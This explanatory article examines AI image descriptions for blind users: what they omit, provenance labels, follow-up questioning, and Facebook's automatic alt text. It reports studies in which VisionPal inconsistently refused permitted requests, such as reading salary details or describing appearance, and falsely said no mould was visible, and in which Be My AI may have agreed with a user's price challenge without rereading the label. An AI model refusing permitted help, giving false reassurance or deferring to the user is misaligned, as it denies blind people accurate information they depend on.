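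A record can also state when and where a camera took a photo. Credentials are therefore useful for the photo of the fallen tree, since a capture date in 2019 would contradict "this morning". But credentials don't establish that a caption is true, and because using them is optional, a missing record doesn't indicate that an image is fake.

An invisible watermark is a signal in the image that software can detect. Unlike a visible watermark, it gives sighted readers no advantage over blind readers. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* recommends combining invisible watermarks with credentials because the watermarks can survive cropping, rotation and screenshots. It also recommends fingerprints, which identify an image by matching it against a database.

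C2PA's design guidance requires text alternatives for every visual indicator of Content Credentials, along with screen reader support. Platforms' own labels have fallen short of this standard. Ide and colleagues asked 13 blind or low-vision people and 15 sighted people to explore AI-generated posts on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Eight sighted participants pointed out watermarks and five interacted with one-line AI labels, but no blind or low-vision participant noticed either. Instagram's alt text for one post described a model standing confidently in a subway station but did not mention that the image was AI-generated.

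Sighted participants also missed most of the labels, so part of the problem is design that works poorly for everyone. Screen reader users had extra trouble because some labels came deep in the page or lacked a proper heading. One participant noticed a disclosure immediately when it was in the title, because the screen reader announces the title as the page opens. Most preferred to hear about AI use before the content. The study was small and used posts whose creators had disclosed using AI. Platforms may have improved their labels since.

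News publishers could avoid some of these problems by sending a description with the photo. According to IPTC's *C2PA FAQs*, an extension to the standard lets them add captions and accessibility information to an image's metadata. An app would still have to read that metadata and pass it on.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has required disclosure of some AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide image generators must mark the output in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply, so the duty now covers old and new systems. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that companies don't have to mark content that was in circulation before August.

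Those who use AI to create deepfakes, meaning images, audio or video that people could mistake for the real thing, must clearly label them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the disclosure must be made by the time a person is first exposed to the content and must meet applicable accessibility requirements. A label that a screen reader can't access could therefore be a legal problem as well as a design fault. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced in June a voluntary code with practical steps for complying.

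The image of the flooded station would probably need a label under these rules if someone generated it now. The rally photo would need one only if the editor used AI. The rules don't cover the fallen tree image because it is a real photo with a false caption, like most of the images in the Community Notes.

### Separating what is seen, recorded and suspected

The description should make clear where each claim comes from. In the table, the metadata and labels are invented like the posts themselves.

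| Source of the claim | Flooded station | Rally | Fallen tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the image | "People wade through a flooded station. The letters on the signs don't form words." | "A crowd fills a square. A man in a yellow hat appears in three places." | "A fallen tree lies across two parked cars. The shop signs are in Polish." |
| Label or metadata | "The post has an 'AI-generated' label." | "The file's record lists an edit but gives no details." | "The file's record gives a capture date of March 2019." |
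| Model's suspicion | None needed | "Someone may have copied part of the crowd. I can't confirm this." | "The caption may be wrong, because it reads 'Lisbon, this morning'." |

The model should describe the image before anyone asks whether it is genuine. Given Kim and colleagues' findings on stated reasons, a model that has already labelled an image fake may describe details that fit that label. An oddity in the first description, such as the repeated man, is better evidence than one the model mentions only when justifying its answer.

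If an image has no label or metadata, the description can leave out whether it is authentic unless the reader asks. The answer should be "I found no record of where this image came from", which doesn't suggest that the image is either real or fake. "This looks like a genuine photo" is risky even when true, because the reader may take it as support for the caption.

Alt text has to show whether "AI-generated" refers to the picture or to its description, since some apps add that phrase to alt text that a model wrote. For an image of a flooded railway station, the description might read: "AI-generated image, according to a label on the post. People wade through waist-deep water in a railway station. The letters on the platform signs don't form words."

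## Recovering omissions through follow-up questions

Any description short enough to listen to leaves out most of the image. Assistants such as Be My AI let the reader ask about what was left out, which works well if the reader knows what to ask. A tenant who has heard only Description A of the rental photograph, for example, has no particular reason to ask about the ceiling.

### What the VisionPal diaries recorded

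In a diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, participants used the researchers' app, VisionPal, in their daily lives. All of them had already used Seeing AI or Be My AI. They asked follow-up questions in 375 entries (68%), with 626 questions in total and up to seven in one conversation.

The first descriptions averaged 2.91 out of 3 on the study's accuracy scale, which didn't measure omissions. The follow-up questions are better evidence of what was missing. Participants asked how much sugar a serving contained, whether a shirt was clean and whether a sausage was cooked. One sculptor started 46 conversations, often about his own clay pieces, and wanted details such as the size of a mug's handle compared with its body.

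The researchers judged that the photo contained enough evidence to answer 549 of the questions.

| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Abstention | 59 | 10.8% |
| Question ignored, or technical failure | 22 | 4.0% |

The study's 22.2% error rate is the share of all questions, including unanswered ones, that got a partly or entirely false answer. Among the 468 questions VisionPal answered, 26% of the answers were at least partly false. Incomplete answers were much rarer, so asking directly often replaced an omission with an error. Newer models may do better than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o used in the study.

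Questions about text were the most common and got the least reliable answers. Of 156 questions about text or graphics, VisionPal answered 54 with false details and abstained on 28. Some errors involved only a small detail, such as the dose on a medicine label. VisionPal mostly abstained when the text seemed sensitive, and it tended to answer even when it couldn't read the text.

The AI's treatment of sensitive material was also inconsistent, although the researchers had added no content rules. It read one participant a whole letter about his salary but refused to read similar details to another. It refused to tell one participant about gender or eye colour but described two others' appearance to them.

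Even a specific question could get a wrong answer. One participant asked whether there was any blue mould on a piece of cheese, and VisionPal replied that none was visible, though a friend standing nearby could see it. This was a false statement rather than an omission, and it was worse than no answer because it wrongly reassured the participant.

The participant who compared getting information to "pulling teeth" started conversations in only six of her 26 entries. She preferred apps that gave her more information without prompting. Other participants avoided the chat because it took too long or because they would have had to dictate in public. The 176 entries without a follow-up are therefore hard to interpret, because some people had what they needed, some didn't think it was worth asking, and some may not have known that anything was missing.

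### Ways of steering the answer

Be My AI, by contrast, gave its users too many words. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues collected 418 interactions from 11 participants, 55 in a lab and 363 during ten days of everyday use. In everyday use, people typically entered about 10 words and heard about 160 in reply. The median conversation had three turns and the longest had 21.

The researchers taught participants the first five techniques in this table. Participants came up with the last two themselves.

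| Technique | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a reply | "Not helpful" | Six participants didn't favour it in the lab, partly because it was so unspecific |
| Asking for more or less detail | "Less details" | Six used it in everyday life, mostly to shorten replies |
| Stating a goal | "I follow a low carb diet. Is this a good food for me?" | Eight said they liked it |
| Giving reasons | Asking about cups near the soup to avoid a spill | Participants found it the hardest to learn |
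| Describing an object's appearance | "The sanitizer has the blue cap" | Ten liked it in the lab, but it appeared in under 7% of everyday interactions |
| Splitting up a task | Asking which shelf, then where on the shelf | Nine used it in everyday life |
| Challenging an answer | "Does the price actually say $69.99?" | The app corrected itself |

Describing an object's appearance has an obvious drawback for someone who has never seen it. One participant couldn't describe her own keychain.

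Splitting up a task is the most useful of these strategies against omissions, because each part gets its own question. One participant adopted it after the app left out things it classified as inappropriate. When another photographed a large restaurant menu, the app repeatedly skipped whole sections. She suggested that it first list the sections, such as appetizers and desserts, and then ask which she wanted to hear. She could then have asked about desserts without guessing that the menu had any.

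A customer challenged the price after the app said that a dog bed cost $699.90. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had reread the label or simply agreed with the customer. "Read the price again, one digit at a time" is a safer request because it doesn't supply the answer.

Of the 363 everyday interactions, 286 were short and the participant reported success. Another 53 were fairly short and unsuccessful. The other 24 lasted between 8 and 21 turns, with mixed results. But a participant would also report success if the description omitted a warning on a packet and they never learned of it. The study also didn't test the techniques on the same photos, so it shows which ones people found natural but not which recover the most information.

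### Questions nobody thinks to ask

A follow-up question recovers an omission only if the reader asks it and the answer is right:

share of omissions recovered = share the reader asks about × share of those answered correctly

Suppose a reader asks about 30% of the important facts that a description leaves out. At VisionPal's rate of 56.6% correct answers, the reader recovers about 17% of the omitted facts. A model that answered every question correctly would raise this only to 30%. The "know but cannot tell" results suggest that models could supply many of the missing facts, but readers would get only the ones they ask about.

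Readers may notice that a description lacks something they expect, such as a cooking time, but other gaps are harder to spot. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people, one of whom used Seeing AI to read forms. The app read the words beside a checkbox and the questions on the form, but didn't mention the box or the blank spaces for answers, so the result sounded like a complete document.

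Hearing an overview first can help users think of questions. *SweeperBot* (2025) describes a tool for exploring 3D models by asking questions. One blind participant, exploring a model of a desk, struggled to think of any until she heard a general answer about what it looked like. The overview can also narrow her questions, since she is more likely to ask about drawers it mentions than about a crack it leaves out.

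Some people deliberately learn what to ask. In *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025), 20 blind people described how they used generative AI. One collected her sighted friends' three favourite photos, with their reasons for choosing them, to learn what to ask Be My AI about how a picture looks. She now knows to ask whether her finger is in the shot. This is a good habit, but it teaches her only one question at a time, and only about problems that a sighted friend happens to mention.

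### Helping the assistant find what matters

Stating the purpose first is the most promising fix, because the reader doesn't have to guess what the description left out. "I'm deciding whether to rent this flat" makes the damp patch relevant even if the tenant has never thought about damp. In the lab study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, eight of the nine participants who practised stating a goal said they would do so again. One later found that Be My AI retained his goal when he sent more photos in the same conversation.

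At the time, Be My AI didn't accept a question with the first photo, and six of the 11 participants considered this a serious limitation. They already knew what they wanted but had to wait for a general description first. An app can fix this by letting users state their purpose when they send the photo. The study didn't measure whether stating a goal led to descriptions that included facts the default one had left out.

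People also tend to ask a narrow question instead of stating their purpose. One participant was deciding whether to wear high heels to a concert, but asked only whether it was wet outside. A correct "no" would not have covered gravel or steps. Mentioning the heels could have prompted the app to describe those hazards too.

A user could also ask, "What would a sighted person notice first?" This question doesn't require the user to suspect an omission either, but none of these studies tested it. The answer might well be the sofa, which fills much more of the rental photograph than the damp patch. A better question is "What, if anything, might put a sighted person off renting this flat?" It still needs testing on photos of rooms without faults, since asking for faults may lead a model to invent some.

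The assistant could also end its description with a list of things it detected but didn't describe. "I can also describe the ceiling, the walls and the plant" gives the tenant no reason to choose the ceiling, while "there is also a mark on the ceiling" does. The list can't include anything the model failed to detect, and a long list would again make the response too wordy. A participant in the *SweeperBot* study suggested a related idea, a pool of questions that had already produced useful answers for other people.

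Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025), in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People*, tested something close to that pool. For each new photo, their system found the four most similar photos in a collection of 491 and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the questions that blind people had asked about them. In the hidden-question test described earlier, descriptions written with these past questions answered 70 of the 92 questions, compared with 58 for descriptions written without them. One person can therefore benefit from another's questions. A tenant who has never worried about damp might hear about it because an earlier tenant asked, but the system can't help with a problem that nobody has ever asked about.

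Finally, the assistant can ask the user a question. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose this as one of nine behaviours for visual assistants, based on the VisionPal study, but they haven't tested it. Be My AI's instructions, which they extracted while preparing the test with past questions, already let it ask for details or another photo if it couldn't solve the problem at first. That condition doesn't cover a confident but incomplete description, because nothing in a correct description of the sofa indicates that the problem is unsolved.

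A clarifying question also makes the user take an extra turn, which is annoying for someone in a hurry or in public. The assistant should ask one only when the answer would change the description. For the rental photograph, a useful question is "Are you thinking of renting the flat or buying the furniture?"

### Comparing several descriptions

Two models may leave out different things, so a second model's description can reveal what the first omitted. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* introduced a prototype that automates the comparison. It collects nine descriptions of an image, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another model splits them into single claims and sorts these into agreements, disagreements and "unique mentions", details that only one model gives.

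A detail that appears in only one model's description also shows what the other models left out. In the study, one model's description mentioned that a photo of a dragonfly was out of focus. A participant who often posts photos online said he would probably have missed this if he had used only ChatGPT.

The 15 blind and low-vision participants had up to four minutes per image to point out statements that seemed unreliable. They received either a single description, a list of all nine, or the prototype's summary with a merged description.

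| What participants saw | Unreliable statements identified per image | Perceived reliability, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Summary and merged description | 2.62 | 3.93 |

The last row shows a 4.9-fold improvement over a single description, but nine descriptions also contain more false statements to find than one does. Participants weren't simply flagging claims indiscriminately, because 13 of the 104 factual claims they flagged as wrong or speculative when using the summary were sound, compared with 5 of 23 for a single description. The study didn't count how many missing facts participants learned about.

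Participants treated disagreement between models as a sign of error, which can lead people to reject a correct detail because some models left it out. One participant distrusted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had included it. A tenant might likewise dismiss a damp patch on the ceiling that appears in one description out of nine. The summary should therefore distinguish descriptions of a ceiling in good condition from descriptions that leave the ceiling out. The app could then prompt the models that left it out to describe its condition.

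The invented rates used earlier for the rental photograph show how much comparing descriptions might help. The model left out the damp six times in ten, so the chance of damp was still about 6% after one description that didn't mention it. If three such models omit the damp independently, all three leave it out in 0.6³, or 22%, of the photos that show it. The chance of damp after three descriptions that don't mention it is then about 2.3%.

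Real models probably miss some of the same details, because they learn from similar captions. If half the damp patches that each model omits are omitted by all three, the chance that damp is present when none of the three descriptions mentions it is 3.8%. Running the same model three times is likely to help even less.

### Checking with other senses and other people

Blind people checked descriptions in their own ways before any such prototype existed. Participants whom Alharbi and colleagues interviewed in 2023 tried apps in familiar, low-risk settings, used touch and sound, asked sighted people, and compared apps and devices. One used Be My AI in a bar he knew well and found that it named brands the bar didn't sell. Another used an app that identified a package as possibly an ice pop, but could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. A third shook cans to tell beans from tomatoes.

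Comparing apps didn't always resolve uncertainty. When one participant photographed a room with TapTapSee and Seeing AI, one app labeled an object a clock and the other labeled it a hat, leaving him unsure whether it was either.

Most of these checks test something a description has already claimed. Touch can also reveal what the description left out, but only within reach. A tenant visiting the flat might find the bucket with a cane but can't feel the ceiling, and neither touch nor a cane works on a listing photo. Participants tended not to use AI for tasks where they couldn't easily verify the answer, such as finding stains on clothes.

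Users can test an app for omissions in a familiar setting by photographing ten things with faults they already know about, such as a chipped mug or a torn cushion, and counting how often the first description mentions the fault. Ten photos give only a rough rate, but even that would help the user judge how far to trust a description that mentions no fault.

Human help is the most direct remedy for an unsuspected omission because a sighted person can mention a problem that nobody asked about. But sighted helpers can also be wrong. One person interviewed by Tang and colleagues recalled an AI description of someone's hands on a braille book. A trained Aira agent agreed with the description, but the interviewee later learned from an online group that the "book" looked more like a sheet of candy buttons. Hearing the AI's description first may have influenced the agent, so it is better to ask a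 helper to describe the picture before telling them what the app said.

Participants in the same study reported that sighted people also overlooked details, such as a small mark on a wall or a blurred bird, that AI descriptions had included. One participant used Be My AI for a full description and asked volunteers only specific questions. Asking volunteers an open question as well, such as "Is there anything here you'd want to know about before renting?", can reveal omissions the user didn't suspect.

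Checking also takes effort, and people check less as their trust grows. One VisionPal participant gradually stopped checking answers after the app had been right many times. An undiscovered omission looks like another correct answer, so it can only encourage people to check less.

### A worked conversation

No study has compared all these fixes. The last column of this table is a judgement about the rental photograph, not a test result.

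| Fix | Evidence so far | Could it reveal the damp to a tenant who doesn't suspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose first | Blind users tried it and liked it, but nobody measured the facts recovered | Yes, if the model detects the damp |
| Ask what a sighted person would notice | Untested | Perhaps, if the question mentions renting |
| List undescribed items | Suggested by users, but untested | Yes, if the list names the fault |
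| Have the assistant ask back | Proposed, but untested | Yes, if it asks about the purpose |
| Use other people's past questions | Tested on 92 photos, with researchers as judges | Yes, if someone has asked about damp before |
| Compare several models | Tested with 15 BLV users for unreliable statements, not omissions | Yes, if at least one model mentions it |
| Ask a sighted person | Reported in interviews | Yes, if the question is open |
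| Use touch or sound | Reported in interviews | Not from a photo |

In an invented conversation, the tenant sends the photo and hears Description A. The tenant explains that they are deciding whether to rent the flat, and asks what in the photo could affect that decision. The app replies that there is a damp patch on the ceiling with a bucket under it. If the tenant had asked "Is it a nice room?", the app might only have praised the window.

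The tenant then asks how large the patch is and whether the roof is still leaking. A good reply would compare the patch with something of familiar size, such as the bucket, and add that one photo can't show whether the leak has stopped. Next the tenant asks which parts of the room the photo doesn't show, which would be worth asking even if the app had found no damp. The app answers that the wall behind the camera and the floor behind the sofa are out of view.

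To check the answer, the tenant sends the same photo to an app that uses a different model. They give the purpose again but don't mention the ceiling, so the second model can't just repeat what the prompt suggests. If its description also includes the damp, the tenant can ask the landlord what caused it and when it was repaired. If not, the tenant asks the second app what condition the ceiling is in. If the two apps' answers still conflict, a sighted friend can look at the photo without hearing either description first.

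## Running automatic alt text on social platforms

Someone scrolling through a social feed with a screen reader passes dozens of photos and asks about few of them, so the automatic description is often all they hear. Facebook has generated these descriptions since 2016 and has published many of its design decisions.

### A short list and a high threshold

Before automatic alt text, screen reader users on Facebook heard only the name of the person who shared a photo, followed by the word "photo", according to Facebook (2016). Automatic alt text added a list, such as "Image may contain: two people, smiling, sunglasses, sky, tree, outdoor." The list started with people, then objects, then the scene. Facebook's *Under the hood* explains that the engineers used object recognition because models that wrote whole sentences were not yet accurate enough.

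Facebook's automatic alt text could name only about 100 things. According to Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021) in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, 30 annotators picked three to ten prominent things in each of a random selection of photos. Facebook took the 200 most frequent and removed 103. It dropped gender terms because a photo can't establish someone's gender, "young" and "happy" because they depend on context, and "landmark" because it was hard for an algorithm to learn.

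Suppose a friend posts the rental photograph with the words "Home sweet home". The joke is the bucket under the leak. With invented confidence scores and a cut-off of 80%, the system would treat the photo like this:

| Fact | On the list? | Confidence | Spoken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | Yes | 99% | Yes |
| Sofa | Yes | 95% | Yes |
| Plant | Yes | 84% | Yes |
| Window | Yes | 71% | No |
| Bucket | No | None | No |
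| Damp patch | No | None | No |

The listener hears "Image may contain: sofa, plant, indoor" and may well reply "Lovely!" With a better camera, the description might include the window, but no photo could make it include the damp patch.

Raising the cut-off removes correct labels as well as wrong ones. Suppose 100 photos out of 1,000 show a dog. At a cut-off of 50%, the system labels 110 photos "dog", 88 of them correctly, so precision is 80% and coverage is 88%. At a cut-off of 80%, it labels 75 photos "dog", 71 of them correctly, so precision rises to 95% and coverage falls to 71%.

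Facebook required a precision of at least 80% for every concept, and Hanley and colleagues report a confidence threshold as high as 98% for a few sensitive ones. If the confidence scores are accurate, the rule given earlier for training rewards, *p* > *h* ÷ (*h* + *m*), justifies a threshold of 80% when a false statement is four times as bad as an omission, and 98% when it is 49 times as bad.

A list of labels can be unreliable even when each label is fairly reliable. If each of six labels is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all six are right only 26% of the time. At 95% per label, that rises to 74%.

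Facebook had good reason to be cautious. Schiller and Farivar (2017), in *Accessibility Research*, give the example of a system that mistakes a small woman for a child. A blind user who knows that their friend has no children might then post an embarrassing comment. But omissions can also lead to embarrassment, as in the "Lovely!" example.

A bare list can still be useful when the post supplies the context. Fortune (2016) gave the example of a photo captioned "Sunday night splurge!", where "pizza, food" is all a reader needs. A list fails when the meaning depends on how the things in the photo relate. When an artist ran famous photographs through the system, it described one of President Kennedy's car in Dallas, moments before his assassination, as "Ten people, car." Hanley and colleagues also quote the accessibility advocate Chancey Fleet calling the feature "famously useless in the blind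 community".

### The field study and the 2021 expansion

In *Automatic Alt-text*, Wu, Wieland and colleagues (2017) tested the system on about 9,000 people who used Facebook's iOS app with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. They randomly assigned people to receive the descriptions or not, and collected two weeks of activity data and survey answers. People who received the descriptions found photos easier to interpret and Facebook more useful.

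Schiller and Farivar give figures from about 550 participants who identified as blind or visually impaired. Asked about the last few photos they remembered, 42% of those with descriptions said it was extremely hard to tell what the photos were about, compared with 73% of those without. Another 23% of those with descriptions found it somewhat easy, compared with 2% of those without.

These differences are large, and random assignment makes them more convincing than most results in this field. But the test group knew they had an experimental feature, and the survey measured how easy photos seemed, not whether people had understood them. Someone who heard "Ten people, car" might have rated that photo somewhat easy. Participants' suggestions are more informative about the omissions, with 29% wanting the system to read text in images and 26% wanting more about the people.

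Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021) announced a much larger vocabulary of over 1,200 concepts. Engineers trained the new model on billions of public Instagram images and their hashtags instead of hand-labelled photos. Descriptions now began with "May be". They stayed short by default because users wanted more detail mainly about photos from friends and family. A menu offered a longer version that gave counts and positions and ranked objects as "primary", "secondary" or "minor".

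The system ranks things by how large they look in the picture, so it would describe the damp patch as minor if it mentioned it at all. Facebook also kept its threshold and said it had intentionally left out concepts it couldn't identify reliably. The expansion therefore let the system name more things, but it still left out uncertain facts without notice. Later that year, Facebook cut back its use of face recognition, and the descriptions stopped naming friends who had agreed to it.

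A larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee a fuller description either. In November 2022, Levine (2022) found that Instagram had described one of his photos as "May be an image of snow".

### Explaining away a wrong caption

A threshold reduces errors but doesn't help readers recognize the ones that remain. For *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) gave six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with captions from Microsoft's software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four lacked something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that some captions would be wrong, and the captions were worded tentatively.

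Participants mostly believed the captions even when they were wrong. One tweet from Hillary Clinton said that some people think our best days are behind us. The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant decided that the caption would fit the tweet if the man were older. She had said that she normally checks photos with her daughter before retweeting them, but thought she would probably have retweeted this one. Another tweet asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, but the caption described a person with a tennis racquet, and a participant guessed that the player might be gay.

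MacLeod and colleagues then tested whether wording could make people more sceptical. They gave 100 blind and visually impaired people ten tweets each and phrased the doubt in one of four ways.

| | In words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Stresses being right | "I'm really confident that's a cat" | "There's an 80% chance that's a cat" |
| Stresses being wrong | "There's a small chance I could be wrong" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong" |

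Words and numbers worked about equally well. Stressing the chance of error lowered trust in captions that didn't fit their tweets from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale, and lowered ratings of how much those captions helped people understand the image from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5. For captions that did fit, helpfulness ratings rose from 3.8 to 4.0. The effects are small, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four ratings as if they came from four people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

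Two of the four fitting captions were wrong, although MacLeod and colleagues regard the higher ratings for these captions as a good result. One described a pair of otters as a bear, under a tweet about wildlife photos, and the other mentioned broccoli in a plate of pasta with pesto. The wording seems to have encouraged people to judge a caption by whether it fit the tweet, which doesn't reveal an error that also fits.

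It also depends on the software's confidence being accurate. The software identified an alligator on a golf course as a horse with 98% confidence, so one version of that caption began, "There's no way I'm wrong about this."

Doubt about a caption also doesn't reveal what it omits. The image in a tweet about the "most disrespectful sandwiches ever made" was captioned "a close up of a sandwich". The joke was how little was on the sandwiches, such as one tiny piece of cheese for two slices of bread. The phrase "I'm not completely sure" makes a reader doubt that the image shows a sandwich, which it does, without hinting at how little is on it.

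In Facebook's own earlier tests, participants said that spoken confidence ratings felt ominous or robotic and made them believe the system less, so Facebook dropped the ratings. But given MacLeod and colleagues' results, a little disbelief seems beneficial. A reasonable compromise is to express specific doubt only when confidence is low, since putting "May be" in front of every description doesn't help readers decide which ones to question.

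### How rarely people write their own

Facebook automated its descriptions partly because so few people write them. In 2016, Twitter instead let users add their own, but they had to turn the feature on in the accessibility settings. Gleason, Carrington and colleagues (2019), in *It's almost like they're trying to hide it*, collected 1.09 million tweets with images over five days in June 2018 and found that only 0.1% had alt text. Just three of the 50 most-followed accounts had ever used the feature.

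Blind users encountered alt text somewhat more often. Gleason and colleagues reconstructed one day's timeline for each of 94 blind users and found alt text on an average of 4.6% of photo tweets. After the researchers removed accounts that seemed to be bots, they found that people who had started writing descriptions did so for about half of their images. The researchers rated 83% of these people's descriptions good or great, and most of the suspected bots' descriptions irrelevant or only somewhat relevant.

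Twenty people who wrote alt text said they sometimes left it out because they forgot, were in a hurry or didn't know what to include. At the time, they also couldn't add a description after posting.

Making the alt text option easier to find probably increases its use. Digital Seams' *Image descriptions on Bluesky* (2025) found alt text on 19.9% of image posts in a week's sample of about 2.8 million, after removing the most active bots. Bluesky shows the option more prominently than Twitter did in 2018, and users can turn on a setting that requires alt text before they post. But Bluesky attracts different people, so the rate can't be attributed to design alone.

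Websites do better than social platforms, though the baseline is different. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation, checked a million popular home pages and found that 18.5% of images lacked alt text, not counting those whose authors had deliberately left it empty. Of the images with alt text, 13.4% had questionable or repetitive text, such as "image" or a file name. At least one image lacked alt text on 55.5% of pages.

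That last figure was 53.1% in 2026, according to A11y News' *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*, although WebAIM's *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reported that accessibility errors of all kinds had increased. These surveys detect missing alt text but don't check whether existing text leaves out facts, so a site could bring its count of missing text to zero by generating a caption for every image, however poor the captions were.

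### Where the text comes from now

The author, the platform or the reader's own device can supply a description, and each has different information about why the image is there.

| Source | Example | Information about the purpose | Who can improve the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Bluesky posts | The author's own reason for posting | The author |
| Platform | Facebook's "May be" lists | None, unless the system uses the post's words | The author, if they know it exists |
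| Reader's device | Gemini in TalkBack | Whatever the reader says or shares | The reader, by asking questions |

Platform-generated alt text is now common. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025) lists Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn and Microsoft Office among the services that produce it. Facebook's current descriptions may read quite differently from those in its detailed account, which dates from 2021, before vision-language models were widespread. On the wider web, the website-building system Drupal counted 12,465 sites with its AI Image Alt Text module installed in the week of 15 November 2026. Accessible Social's *Alt Text on Bluesky* notes that X, formerly Twitter, has an alt text reminder similar to Bluesky's.

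People often don't know how a platform describes the photos they post. When Facebook's system was new, it generated text only for photos that screen reader users viewed, its lead researcher explained in the American Foundation for the Blind's *What Facebook Wants You to Know about Automatic Alternative Text*. Hanley and colleagues report that Facebook considered asking people to check the text for their photos first, but worried that this would be a lot of work for them and would make blind users feel indebted. By 2019, people could replace the automatic text after posting a photo.

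On 3 July 2019, an outage stopped Facebook's images from loading and left the automatic alt text in their place. Many sighted people discovered the feature this way, and users promptly complained on Twitter about how vague the descriptions were.

### Does automatic text displace authors?

The American Foundation for the Blind accepts that a vague description can be better than no description, but calls that "a dangerously low bar". It warns of "automated inclusion", in which a company generates alt text, considers the problem solved and stops encouraging people to write their own. That would be a loss because people know things about their own images that a model can't see. One description that Gleason and colleagues rated great began "Styx the dog", and a model could identify the dog but not its name. Similarly, only the friend who posted "Home sweet home" knows for certain that the joke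 is about the leak.

On the other side is the 0.1%. Automation could hardly displace authors on Twitter in 2018, because almost nobody was writing.

A simple calculation shows when displacement would outweigh the benefit. Let an author's description be worth 1 and an automatic one *a*, and let *w* be the share of images that authors describe without automation. If a share *d* of those descriptions disappears because of automation, the platform gains *a* on every image that had nothing and loses 1 − *a* on every displaced description. Automation helps on average when:

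*a*(1 − *w*) > *wd*(1 − *a*)

Suppose an automatic description is worth a tenth of an author's. The measured shares then give these limits:

| Images | Described by authors | Displacement that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, June 2018 | 0.1% | None, even if every author stopped |
| Blind users' Twitter timelines, October 2018 | 4.6% | None, even if every author stopped |
| Bluesky, July 2025 | 19.9% | 45% |
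| People who had begun writing alt text on Twitter | 49.8% | 11% |

The danger is therefore greatest in communities that already describe their images. If automatic text is worth half as much as an author's, even in the last row's group, readers would lose out only if every author stopped writing descriptions. None of these studies measured how many authors stop, so the worry is plausible but unproven.

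The calculation also assumes that automatic text is never worse than nothing. The participant who would have retweeted the "skateboarder" gives reason to doubt this, because without a caption she would have known she was missing information and asked her daughter. A thin description can also keep a reader from getting a better one. TalkBack offers Gemini's descriptions for images that lack alt text, so it might not offer one for an image already labeled "May be an image of snow."

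Automatic alt text works best on screenshots of text, which Digital Seams found to be very common on Bluesky. Gleason and colleagues (2020) built Twitter A11y, a tool that read the text in screenshots, reused alt text from elsewhere on the web and generated captions. It raised the share of images with alt text in 50 blind users' timelines from 7.6% to 78.5%, before asking people to describe the rest. The researchers estimated that 57.5% of its descriptions were high quality. These results strongly support adding automatic alt text where it is missing, but only weakly support using it to replace descriptions that users already write.

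However, authors aren't always a better source than the model. A landlord knows why a rental photograph is on the page but has a reason not to mention problems with the ceiling. Platforms should put the author's text first, if there is any, and always offer a clearly labelled model description as well.

### Checks before release

Every automatic description needs a label that names its source, such as "Automatic description". If the author later approves or rewrites the text, the label should change.

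Authors should be able to see the text and edit or replace it at any time. Showing them a draft first may tempt them to accept it, so the app could begin with an empty box and a question such as "What would someone miss if they couldn't see this?" Before releasing the feature to everyone, the platform can give it to a random half of authors and compare how many in each half write their own alt text. This would directly measure how much the feature displaces alt text written by authors, much as Facebook's field study measured the benefit to readers.

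Checking for omissions requires reviewers who can see both the photo and the post. They might take 300 random posts and write down the fact a reader most needs from each one before reading the automatic text. If the text omits that fact in 45 posts, the estimated omission rate is 15%, plus or minus about four points. Reviewers should also record whether the missing concept was off the list, below the threshold or subject to a content rule, because each needs a different fix. They should sample posts with very short descriptions separately.

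Blind users need a way to report a description from within the screen reader, without searching through a menu. They can report a caption that doesn't fit the post, but they can't report that it omits a leak if they don't know about the leak. A button for requesting more detail would help, because frequent requests about one kind of photo suggest that its descriptions leave something out. The platform could also pass the request to the author anonymously, which would avoid the sense of debt that worried Facebook. The friend who posted "Home sweet home" would learn that somebody wanted to know what was in the picture, and could tell them about the bucket.
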